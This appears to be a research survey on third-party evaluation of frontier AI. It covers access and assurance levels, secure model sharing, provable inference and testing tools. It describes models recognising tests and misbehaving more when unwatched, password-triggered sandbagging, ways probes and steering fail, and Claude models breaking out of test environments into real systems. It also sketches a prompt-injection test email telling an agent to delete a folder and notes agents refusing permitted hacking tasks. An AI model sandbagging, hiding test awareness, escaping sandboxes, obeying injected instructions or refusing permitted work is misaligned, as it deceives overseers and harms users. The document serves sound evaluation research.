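| **Might suit** | A minor update or low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A step change, where the release decision depends on the results |

AL1 requires more than its label, "black-box model access and minimal information", suggests. Evaluators had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a week or less, which would be too short to meet AL1 regardless of what else Anthropic provided. A member of the public using a chatbot has black-box access in the ordinary sense, but almost nothing else on the AL1 list.

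The three dimensions can't fully replace one another. Access to word probabilities can partly make up for a short testing period because it reduces the number of samples an evaluator needs. But a complete description of the training data won't reliably reveal a backdoor, and a team with only four days can't make much use of a thousand pages of documents.

Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within developers' reach. In January 2026 they found no case of an outside evaluator testing white-box methods on a closed model. That may be changing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that the four assessors OpenAI signed up in November include Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting models' internals and probably needs some access to them. He adds that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

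### AI Assurance Levels: how far to trust the finding

Brundage and colleagues instead propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company's safety and security.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, a few internal documents | Auditors miss abilities that need skilled elicitation, or anything the company hides |
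| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months at least | Grey-box access, internal records, interviews across departments | Problems sit in systems the auditors did not sample, or the company commits skilled fraud |
| **AAL-3, high** | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any process | The company tampers with the monitoring, or several parties collude |
| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Someone uses a method of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

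At AAL-1, auditors accept much of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, for example by repeating a sample of the company's tests. At AAL-3, they can examine the whole company, and AAL-4 audits are meant to be reliable even if the company is actively trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might one day need AAL-4 to verify an AI agreement between the US and China.

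They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

An Access Level describes what a developer hands over for an evaluation, while an AAL describes how much confidence the conclusion deserves. The two scales are easy to confuse, partly because higher assurance requires deeper access. But an evaluator with everything on the AL3 list could still run a badly designed test whose results deserve little confidence. Even a good evaluator with AL3 access might not know about a second model that the company never mentioned. Auditors at AAL-3 are supposed to find such a model by accounting for the company's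 computing power.

High assurance means that an auditor is highly confident in its findings, even if it finds that a company's safeguards are poor. The technical boundaries of the two scales also don't match exactly. Charnock and colleagues class logits, the raw scores behind word probabilities, as grey-box access, while Brundage and colleagues include them at AAL-1. A report that cites either scale should therefore also list what the evaluator received.

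### Why evaluation awareness might require white-box access

Some models can detect that they are being tested, and some behave differently when they do. In May 2026, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, written with AVERI, argued that this makes black-box tests inadequate for detecting deception and other behaviour that could lead to loss of control. A deceptive model that recognised a test could behave well until its release. Reading its chain of thought would help only if the model wrote its suspicion down, so evaluators need to examine the model's internals.

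There is good evidence that models recognise tests without mentioning it. According to O'Brien, the UK institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Asking a model outright whether it is being tested isn't reliable, because the question itself may suggest a test, as Nguyen points out in *Probing and steering evaluation awareness*.

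*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the Opus 4.6 system card, which says Apollo Research received early checkpoints of the model on 24 and 26 January. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also change its behaviour. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the chain of thought of a version of o3. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found unstated awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned being tested in 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to awareness,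 a technique called steering, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

Apollo Research asks that outside evaluators get access to at least raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, models with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer steers its own model to reduce test awareness, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. More generally, it asks that they get whatever access the developer used for its own tests, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

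The last request seems hard to dispute. The evidence for the others is more mixed than Apollo suggests. The o3 experiment required editing the model's written reasoning, which goes beyond ordinary black-box access but doesn't involve looking at activations. Newer evidence also doesn't support Apollo's stronger claim that evaluators must assume awareness is always present and always materially affects black-box results.

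*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the objective of the evaluation did. The correct objective and an incorrect one moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. So a model can look more dangerous in a test than it is in use, perhaps because it has misunderstood the test's objective.

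A small experiment a week later points the other way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The two findings may be compatible, because the added line also hinted at what the test was measuring.

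Evaluation awareness is a real problem, but an evaluator can't assume which way it biases a result. Evaluators can investigate this with white-box access or by comparing tests with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Outside evaluators rarely have those records.

### How reliable are white-box methods?

The most direct trial so far concerns sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were decoys that did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team then had to identify which models were sandbagging.

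*Auditing games for sandbagging* reports that the blue team classified one of five models correctly when it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. Probes are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations, in this case to recognise deception. The team was more than 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and it described one real sandbagger as "the only model that should be deployed". After it got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

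The probes did better than the black-box methods. They detected deception in a sandbagging model across many tests. But the decoys' unusual behavior also triggered them, and the team couldn't tell which signals to trust.

Training worked much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single worked example from the actual test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that messy, open-ended tasks may have no perfect answer to train on, and that outside testers often can't train the model.

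This test involved one blue team and a handful of models in an artificial set-up. Passwords may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model develops by itself. On the other hand, the red team trained the behaviour in directly, so there was no chain of thought to reveal it. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that the UK institute also searched its past test runs for overt sandbagging and found none, though it did find some evaluation awareness.

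Probes for evaluation awareness can also go wrong by learning to recognise a prompt's format instead. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe in the usual way on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using benchmark questions as examples of tests and chat messages as examples of real use. She then had real users' requests rewritten as benchmark-style questions. The probe labelled 94.5% of these requests as tests, but none of a set of conversational test items.

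Training the probe on both formats for both categories cut the false alarms to 7.2%, and the probe then correctly identified all the conversational tests. But neither version flagged any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench, two well-known safety benchmarks, as a test. An evaluator would therefore learn very little from such a probe about whether a model recognised a safety test.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found that a probe's results depend on the wording of its prompts even when the task stays the same. Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting real use, which gave 36 probes for each model. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, some pairs of wordings made awareness of being tested appear to rise steeply with model size (a correlation of 0.94), while others made it appear to fall (−0.82). The choice of model accounted for only 0.8% of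 the variation in scores. Averaging over many wordings would make the measurements more reliable, but adding more test items would hardly help.

These studies used much smaller models than Mythos Preview, so they don't refute Anthropic's 6.5%. But Anthropic's probes also came from contrasting sets of prompts, and different prompts might have given a noticeably different figure. That is a reason to let outsiders repeat the measurement with their own prompts.

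Steering gives more direct evidence, because it changes what a model does. Nguyen found that steering partly recovered abilities that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was hiding on a test of hazardous knowledge. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) reports that Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, but that one of Anthropic's steering trials produced misaligned behaviour 8% of the time. According to the same paper, steering can put a model into internal states that no prompt would produce. The 8% is therefore a good reason to investigate further, but it isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in use.

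Steering may also be too imprecise. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that models think about tests in several ways that affect their behaviour differently, so suppressing them all at once is not a reliable goal.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer says that its new model cannot give serious help with breaking into the control systems of a power station.

An evaluator who can only query the release version might make 300 attempts and get no serious help. If the attempts are independent, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1% for similar prompts. But they can't tell whether the model is unable to help or is declining to, and a cleverer prompt might change the result.

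With full AL1 access, evaluators can rerun the tests on a helpful-only version of the model with the filters off, and read its reasoning. If the model still fails, refusal is no longer a likely explanation. The evaluators might write: "Without its safeguards, the model failed these tasks under the best methods we could develop in four weeks, and we saw no sign in its written reasoning that it was deliberately underperforming."

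AL2 lets evaluators train the model on correct examples. If its score stays low, the claim becomes much stronger. If the score jumps, the claim becomes doubtful. It hardly matters whether the model was hiding the skill or learned it from the examples, because someone who can fine-tune the model could get the help either way. Training is therefore very useful for testing this claim, even though it was poor at identifying sandbaggers in the auditing game.

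With AL3, evaluators can also look for suppressed knowledge in the activations and steer the model away from thinking it is being tested. If nothing changes, that adds some reassurance, but it should add less than the failed fine-tuning did because probes go wrong so easily.

The evaluator has not yet addressed whether this is the model the company will release. At AAL-1, they would mostly take the company's word. At AAL-2, auditors would check that the deployed model matches the one they tested, and repeat some of the developer's own hacking tests. At AAL-3, they could look for another model inside the company that does have the skill, and at AAL-4 they could do so even if the company was trying to hide it. The higher levels mainly give more assurance that the company has been honest and complete. A better scaffold published next year might still turn the same model into a capable attacker,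 so even an AAL-4 auditor should write "we found no way to make it help" and leave any claim that the model "cannot" help to the developer.

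## How can models and tests be shared without leaking?

When an outside evaluator tests an AI system, the developer wants to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone who copies them has the model. The evaluator wants to keep the test questions and answers out of models' training data.

The usual set-up protects the developer better than the evaluator. The weights stay on the developer's servers, which receive every question in readable form, even when the test is meant to be private. Kang (2026) points out in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that evaluators have to trust whoever runs the model not to keep the questions. Many providers promise "zero data retention", but customers can't check whether the provider's software deletes anything. In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported privacy failures at several providers, some involving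 requests marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, then withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 of its connections.

### How risky is each kind of access?

Developers also have reasons to worry about evaluators. From October to December 2025, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, held three workshops on secure outside access to closed AI models, drawing on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation groups, government and cybersecurity. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, May 2026) turned the discussions into a table called the Access–Risk Matrix.

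Each row of the matrix is a kind of access and each column is a risk. The cell where they meet contains a rating and a few words on what could go wrong. "High" means that the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps noticeably, and "low" means that it contributes little or only indirectly. For example:

- Asking the model questions carries a medium risk of theft, because someone who collects enough answers can train an imitation on them (distillation).
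- Reading the model's internals carries a high risk of theft, because the reader may be able to copy the weights.
- Changing the internals carries a high risk of manipulation, such as planting a backdoor or removing a safeguard.

A developer who gets a request for access can read along the matching row and choose protections against the worst risks listed there. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall, and asking the model questions and seeing evaluation results the least risky, though neither is harmless. The paper uses the three Access Levels described earlier but puts raw chains of thought at AL2 instead of AL1.

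The paper then lists technical, procedural and contractual protections. A developer can guard against theft by keeping the weights in secure hardware that allows no exports, logging what evaluators do, and requiring them by contract to destroy data afterwards. The paper recommends guarding against stolen passwords with hardware security keys and a check on the evaluator's own security before access begins. Accounts should expire automatically, since an attacker can easily get in through one left open after an evaluation.

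The ratings are a rough guide at best. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative, and most of their real-world examples didn't involve evaluators. The closest example to evaluator access is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Google, which decides how much access outsiders get to its own models, supported the work by Hurel and colleagues.

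The ratings also ignore how a particular evaluation is set up. The matrix rates the risk that someone who can query a model will find a way around its safeguards as high. But anyone can query a public model, and finding such weaknesses is often the evaluator's job. An evaluator who fine-tunes a separate copy of a model also can't plant a backdoor in the version that customers use. The list of protections has no entry for manipulation, even though manipulation is a large part of why changing a model's internals is so risky. The closest protection is a recommendation, under a different heading, to do fine-tuning in an isolated environment.

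Some of the protections also make things harder for evaluators. A developer who logs every session and reviews the pattern of questions will see the private test items. A strict ban on "distillation-style" data logging could stop evaluators from keeping the transcripts they need as evidence, because distillation and transcript-keeping both involve saving large numbers of the model's answers. A contract with these terms should also state who may read the logs and what evaluators may keep.

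### METR's two security incidents

Attackers have reason to target evaluators. METR, for instance, holds credentials for unreleased models and models without safeguards, and confidential information about how companies train their models. In August, METR (2026) described two incidents from earlier in the year.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google login. The app was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI had written it with little human checking, and a flaw silently switched the login off, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked an agent for its API key, the credential that let METR use a developer's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used up credits worth about $600,000.

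METR was slow to notice the theft because its evaluations routinely use huge amounts of text and produce spurious errors, so a surge in both didn't look strange. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no large bill to alert it, and there was no way to set a spending limit on the key. The theft affected only public models because the researcher had no access to anything more sensitive.

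In May, METR got a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. They probed its public systems, tried stolen passwords and sent phishing messages to staff. They relied heavily on AI agents to look for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR had accidentally made it possible to query one of its databases through its public transcript viewer. The database should have held only non-sensitive material, but it also contained some results from sensitive models. METR took the service down and restored it a few days later without spotting the flaw, which an independent security researcher reported. The attackers had tried the service in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or obtained any private data.

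Both incidents came from familiar security problems, a personal server and a misfiled dataset, rather than exotic attacks on an AI model. Keeping sensitive data separate limited the damage in March, but it partly failed in May because some of the data was stored in the wrong place.

METR has since hired a security lead, isolated its public services from its internal systems and added spending alerts where it can. These measures cost money, so small evaluators may struggle to pass if developers start checking evaluators' security before granting access, as the RUSI paper recommends.

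### How evaluators protect their questions

SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, has published the rules it follows. It keeps a holdout set of tasks that it doesn't share with any outside organization, and regularly runs models on both these and its other tasks. If a model does much better on the tasks that developers might have seen, it may have trained on them.

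Such a comparison needs many questions. Suppose a model gets 70% on 200 shared questions and 60% on 50 held-out ones. With so few questions, the ten-point gap could easily be chance rather than a sign of leakage. The held-out questions might also be harder. An evaluator can check for this by running both sets on older models that were trained before the shared questions existed. If those models show the same gap, difficulty is the likelier explanation.

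SecureBio also puts canary strings, which are unique sequences of characters, in its test files. Developers can search their training data for a string and remove any document that contains it, and the evaluator can search the web for it to find leaks. If a model can recite the string, it has almost certainly seen one of the files in training. But a canary won't keep the test out of training data if a developer doesn't filter for it or if somebody reposts the questions without it.

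For private tests outside the holdout set, SecureBio doesn't give developers the solutions or other scoring information. It reports only overall scores, so that developers can't pick out individual tasks and train their models to pass them. It also forbids companies from training on any part of its evaluations. An evaluator can't enforce such a ban unless it can detect breaches, which is one reason to have a holdout set.

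Sharing only summary scores makes a test harder to cheat on but less useful. If a developer learns only that its model gave dangerous help in 12% of cases, it doesn't know which cases to fix. Outside readers also can't check whether the answers were marked correctly.

Even a holdout set is only partly secret, because an evaluator testing a closed model normally has to send the questions, though not the answers, to the developer's servers. Each run risks leaking the questions, so the evaluator may need to replace them occasionally.

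### Sending the model to the data

Hospitals face a similar problem when a company wants to know whether its medical AI model works on patients in many countries, because they can't freely hand over patients' scans. In federated evaluation, one side sends its model or test to the other, the test runs there, and only the scores leave.

Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, describe a platform, designed by MLCommons, that does this for medical models. It works roughly as follows:

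1. A committee of clinicians, researchers and other interested groups chooses a medical task and decides how to score it.
2. The committee packages the code for preparing the data and scoring the results in containers, which are bundles of software that run the same way on different computers.
3. Each hospital uses this code to prepare and check its own data, then registers a description of the data with a central server.
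4. The owners of the models package them in containers too, and the committee approves them for the test.
5. Each hospital downloads a model, runs it on its own data and scores the output. The run itself doesn't need a network connection.
6. The hospital looks at the scores and decides whether to upload them. The server combines the scores from all the hospitals, and never stores the patients' data or the models.

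In 2022, researchers used MedPerf to test 41 models at 32 sites on six continents, as part of a competition to outline brain tumours in scans. Sharing the scans themselves would typically have required a legal agreement with each hospital, which can take several months.

MedPerf did less to protect the models. Each hospital received a working copy, and in 2023 the protections for model owners were still in development. Users also complained about limited documentation and minimal error logs. Poor logs are especially troublesome in this kind of testing because the model's developers can't look at the data it failed on.

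A developer of a leading general-purpose model is unlikely to send copies of it to 32 sites. Karargyris and colleagues say that MedPerf can also handle models such as GPT-4, which are available only through a company's online service, but the hospital must then send its data to that service and rely on it to comply with privacy law. An evaluator could instead send the test to a sealed environment on the developer's premises, or both sides could use a neutral site.

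Allowing only scores to leave the sealed environment is also a serious restriction when the test is a long task for an AI agent. With only the scores, METR would probably have missed the loopholes that inflated its first estimate for GPT-5.4. A few of the evaluator's staff may therefore need to read transcripts inside the environment. The environment can also fail to contain the model being tested. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during tests that involved third-party environments and broke into three organisations' real systems.

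### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine. Even the company that runs the computer isn't supposed to be able to see inside.

Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains how a customer can use an enclave. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the exact code running in the enclave. The customer compares the attestation with a published fingerprint of code that anyone can inspect. If the two match, the customer sends an encrypted prompt that only the code in the enclave can read.

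An evaluator and a developer could use the same method to keep the test questions hidden from the developer and the model weights hidden from the evaluator. They would first agree on a program that runs the test and releases only the results. After checking the attestation, the developer would send in the encrypted weights and the evaluator would send in the encrypted questions.

AI companies are already interested in the technology for other reasons. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, published with the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025, lists protecting model weights as one of two main reasons to adopt such tools. In November 2026, OpenAI said it was testing private inference, which would let it run models without being able to read customers' prompts.

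An attestation shows which code is running, but not whether that code is safe. Somebody still has to read the code and look for backdoors, and everyone has to trust the company that made the chip. Evaluators often fix a scaffold or a scoring rule halfway through a test, and with an enclave both sides would have to inspect the new code each time.

Recent experience with enclave providers is not very reassuring. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for attempts to use them, which would reveal a breach or misuse. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers. According to Miller, one was apparently Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. This is surprising because enclave providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. But three providers is a tiny sample, and prompts can also leak before they reach an enclave, for example through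 a reseller that handles them in readable form.

### Proving which model gave an answer

An evaluator also needs to know whether the model they tested is the one the public gets. A provider might quietly switch to a cheaper model, and the answers might still look competent. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a possible solution, FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with researchers at several other institutions.

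The provider first publishes a commitment, which is data that ties the provider to one exact set of weights without revealing them. For each answer, the provider produces a cryptographic proof that the committed model generated it. Anyone who has the commitment can check the proof without seeing the weights. If an evaluator records the commitment during a test, customers can later check that their own answers come from the same model.

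Proofs like this used to be too slow to be practical. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026), citing work from 2024, put the best available method at thousands of times slower than running a model normally. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, mentions 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single processor core.

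*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve is much faster. Its test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and is done once per model. The system can then process about 110 tokens per second on one high-end graphics processor. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is almost 19 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds. Compared with running the model normally, the overhead per processor was about 72 times, and about 94 times under the heaviest load.

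Proving 10,000 requests of this length would take about 26 hours on one processor and produce roughly 188 GB of proofs. That is practical for a modest evaluation, but proving everything a popular chatbot writes would be far from practical. A customer or evaluator could instead check a random sample. If a provider swapped the model on 5% of requests, checking 60 random requests would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one swap, as long as the provider couldn't tell in advance which ones would be checked.

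Methods for open models can take less computation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes that providers send a compact fingerprint of the model's activations with each answer. A checker runs the same text through their own copy of the model and compares the fingerprints, which should differ if someone has altered the model. This requires a copy of the weights, so outsiders can't use it by themselves on a closed model.

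FlashProve has two other limits. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the code people run all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand. Second, a valid proof shows only which weights produced an answer, so the provider could weaken the separate filters around the model and the proofs would still pass.

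FlashProve hides the weights from the evaluator but doesn't hide the questions from the provider, which has to process them to produce the proof. An evaluator with a private test would still need an enclave or have to trust the provider to delete the questions.

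## What do shared testing tools do?

Two evaluators can put the same questions to the same model and get very different scores, because their software asks the questions and marks the answers differently. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The evaluators had used different test harnesses, the programs that run a model through a test and score it. (These are different from agent scaffolds, which some developers also call harnesses.) More than two dozen test harnesses exist, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, and scores for supposedly the same test can differ by as much as 20 percentage points.

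### Where the differences come from

Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is B. One program compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. Another has the model write a reply and checks whether the first word is the right letter. If the model gives B the highest probability of the four letters but would start its reply with "Let's consider each option", the first program marks it right and the second marks it wrong.

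The first method is cheap and easy to repeat, but El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that it may favour models that happen to suit the prompt's format. They add that details as small as spacing, or how the program marks the start of the text, can shift some models' scores a lot.

Even the arithmetic can differ. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The usual formula is:

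perplexity = e^(total prediction error ÷ length of the text)

When calculating perplexity, some programs measure the text's length in tokens and others in words. Batzner and colleagues did both for two older Meta models. Llama-2-7B scored 5.47 by tokens and 8.79 by words, while OPT-6.7B scored 10.86 and 12.29. Llama's perplexity is therefore about 50% lower than OPT's by tokens but 28% lower by words, although the models' predictions are the same.

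A common framework removes these accidental differences, as long as evaluators use the same version and settings. It also saves each team from writing its own code to query models, handle errors and record results, and from the mistakes that code might contain. Evaluators can still choose different prompts or graders, but others can see those choices more easily.

### How a test works in Inspect

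Inspect is a free framework that the UK institute released in May 2024 and develops with Meridian Labs, a company founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire. It works with over 20 model providers and comes with more than 200 ready-made tests.

UK AISI's *Inspect* explains that every test has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is usually a table with a column of inputs, such as questions, and a column of targets, such as correct answers. The solver is the method for getting an answer from the model. It can be a single request, or an agent that uses tools over many turns.

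The scorer marks the result using either a fixed rule or a language model. By default, Inspect's built-in scorer for checking facts has the model under test grade its own answers, unless the evaluator names a different grader. An evaluator who compares two models with this default is therefore using a different grader for each.

Tests of agents also need a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can run commands without reaching the evaluator's systems. Inspect writes a log of the whole run.

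Here is a small robustness test in pseudocode. It checks whether an agent summarising a company's emails will obey a malicious instruction hidden in one of them.

```
dataset: 50 inboxes, each in two versions
    clean    = the original emails
    attacked = the same emails, plus one that tells
               the reader to delete the folder /reports

solver: an agent with a command line
    task  = "Summarise the complaints in inbox.txt"
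    limit = 30 messages

sandbox: a new container for every run, with no internet,
    holding inbox.txt and the folder /reports

scorer:
    hijacked = the folder /reports is gone
    useful   = a grader model finds every complaint
               in the summary

run each version 5 times and save the log
```

This makes 500 runs, half of them attacked. If the agent deletes the folder in 30 of the 250 attacked runs and none of the clean ones, the attack success rate is 12%. The clean runs show whether the agent deletes folders even without an attack. The second score is needed because an agent that does nothing would never be hijacked but would also be useless.

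To rerun the test, another evaluator would need:

- all 50 inboxes and the exact wording of the malicious email
- the agent's code, instructions, tools and message limit
- the sandbox's container, including the software installed in it
- the grader model, its instructions and the correct list of complaints
- the exact version of the model under test, the company that served it, and settings such as randomness and reasoning effort
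- the version of Inspect.

Any of these can change the result. With a limit of 10 messages, for example, the agent might run out of turns before reaching the malicious email, which would make it look safer than it is.

The log contains much of this information. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the log records the model, the solver and its settings, and the input, output, target and score for each item. By default, it keeps raw exchanges with the provider's servers only for the first few calls and any that fail. The second evaluator would still need the code and the container.

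Evaluators can use Inspect to correct a score in a log while keeping the old value, the name of the person who changed it and the reason. This record is useful but not tamper-proof, because anyone with the file can edit it directly. Logs can also put recipients at risk. Retrying an interrupted run from a log can execute code named in it, so UK AISI advises people to retry only logs they trust.

### How Inspect compares with other tools

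| Tool | Who develops it | What it suits | Known users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | The UK institute and Meridian Labs | Custom tests, especially of agents | The UK institute, METR, Apollo Research, other government bodies |
| Moonshot | The AI Verify Foundation in Singapore | Ready-made benchmarks | Singapore's institute |
| HELM | Stanford University | Comparing many models on the same fixed tests | Researchers, who also reuse its published results |
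| MLCommons tools | MLCommons | Benchmarks with common rules, such as MLPerf for speed and MedPerf for medical models | Hardware makers, hospitals and medical researchers |

Inspect has the best evidence of current use. Apollo Research gave up its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR has built its cloud testing platform on Inspect, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. The most recent published government tests using Moonshot are the joint exercises of 2025, although the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggested it alongside Inspect in its 2026 guide. Batzner and colleagues reran HELM's tests for their own study this year.

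An evaluator who wants to test an unreleased agent in an unusual scenario will probably need a tool as flexible as Inspect. A company choosing between public chatbots may learn more from HELM, where it can compare existing results.

### Why evaluators read transcripts

Transcripts often show why a model failed, which scores don't. A single transcript can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, so evaluators increasingly use software to search transcripts.

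Inspect Scout, from the UK institute and Meridian Labs, is one such tool. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates it on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The researchers, who include staff of the UK and US institutes and METR, ran every puzzle ten times and got unexpectedly low scores.

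When the researchers read some of the failed attempts, they found agents declining important steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. They then searched all the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This caught a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. They concluded that they needed a more sophisticated scanner, which in these tools is often a second language model that reads each transcript for a particular behaviour. People should check a sample of its judgements, as with any other model that marks answers.

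Dubois and colleagues also suggest which transcripts to read first. An agent that succeeds in suspiciously few steps may have found a shortcut. If runs fail close to a message limit, the task may be badly designed. A model that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones also deserves a close look.

Transluce's Docent summarises and groups transcripts, and answers questions about them. Transluce used it on InterCode, a benchmark in which agents work at a computer terminal, and found that agents were trying to use software packages that weren't installed. Installing them raised GPT-4o's score from 68.6% to 78%. Some of GPT-4o's failures had therefore come from a fault in the test, which an evaluator couldn't have seen from the first score alone.

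Another flaw turned up in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. Its error messages included file paths with words such as "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested. Researchers noticed this only after the benchmark's release, so earlier results may not reflect how models behave in normal use.

Docent can import Inspect's logs, according to Transluce's documentation. A shared log format therefore lets one evaluator examine another's runs in different software without paying to run the model again.

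### Public databases of results

Evaluators publish their results in different formats across papers, blog posts, leaderboards and log files. The EvalEval Coalition launched Every Eval Ever in February 2026 to collect these results in a single format in a public database. As of May 2026, the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results converted from 31 formats.

Each record lists who ran the test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, what settings they used, and what the score means. One field records whether the evaluator was the developer or a third party. Contributors can attach a separate file containing every question and answer. They can also automatically convert logs from Inspect, HELM and a third harness.

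If two results conflict, the database keeps both, and nobody can overwrite a record unnoticed. An automatic check confirms that each record is in the right format, but it can't verify the score.

The database has helped researchers find errors. Batzner and colleagues reran fourteen HELM tests on three models and compared the answers with HELM's official records one by one. On a reasoning test, the official answers from a model called Pythia were blank and had scored zero. When the researchers ran Pythia themselves, it gave real answers and got a low score. On another test, the two runs had used the same instructions but different questions, because data-processing software had ordered the rows differently.

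Sharing results can also save money. IBM Research reports that reproducing the results in the database would cost an estimated up to $370,000, excluding tests of agents and repeated runs, which cost far more.

But the database lacks details that nobody recorded. In 98% of the results, the platform that served the model is missing or marked as unknown, so readers can't tell whether a low score came from a degraded version of the model. Results for agents also depend on the scaffold. On the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark, switching from one scaffold to Claude Code substantially raised accuracy for one version of Claude Opus and lowered it for another. A record that leaves out the scaffold could easily mislead someone choosing between the two versions.

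Other projects are meant to make results easier to find or analyse. Hugging Face launched Community Evals in the same month as Every Eval Ever. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to make a score appear on a model's page with a link to the full record. OpenEval organises its collection by individual question, which makes the tests themselves easier to study.

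### The Engineering Playbook

A framework is only part of what a serious evaluator needs. In June 2026 the UK institute released its Engineering Playbook, an open guide to the rest of its technical set-up, with links to the code where the code is public. It has five parts:

- Evaluate covers tests that others can repeat, that work across providers and that can handle agents.
- Isolate is about running tests safely, with stronger containment for riskier work.
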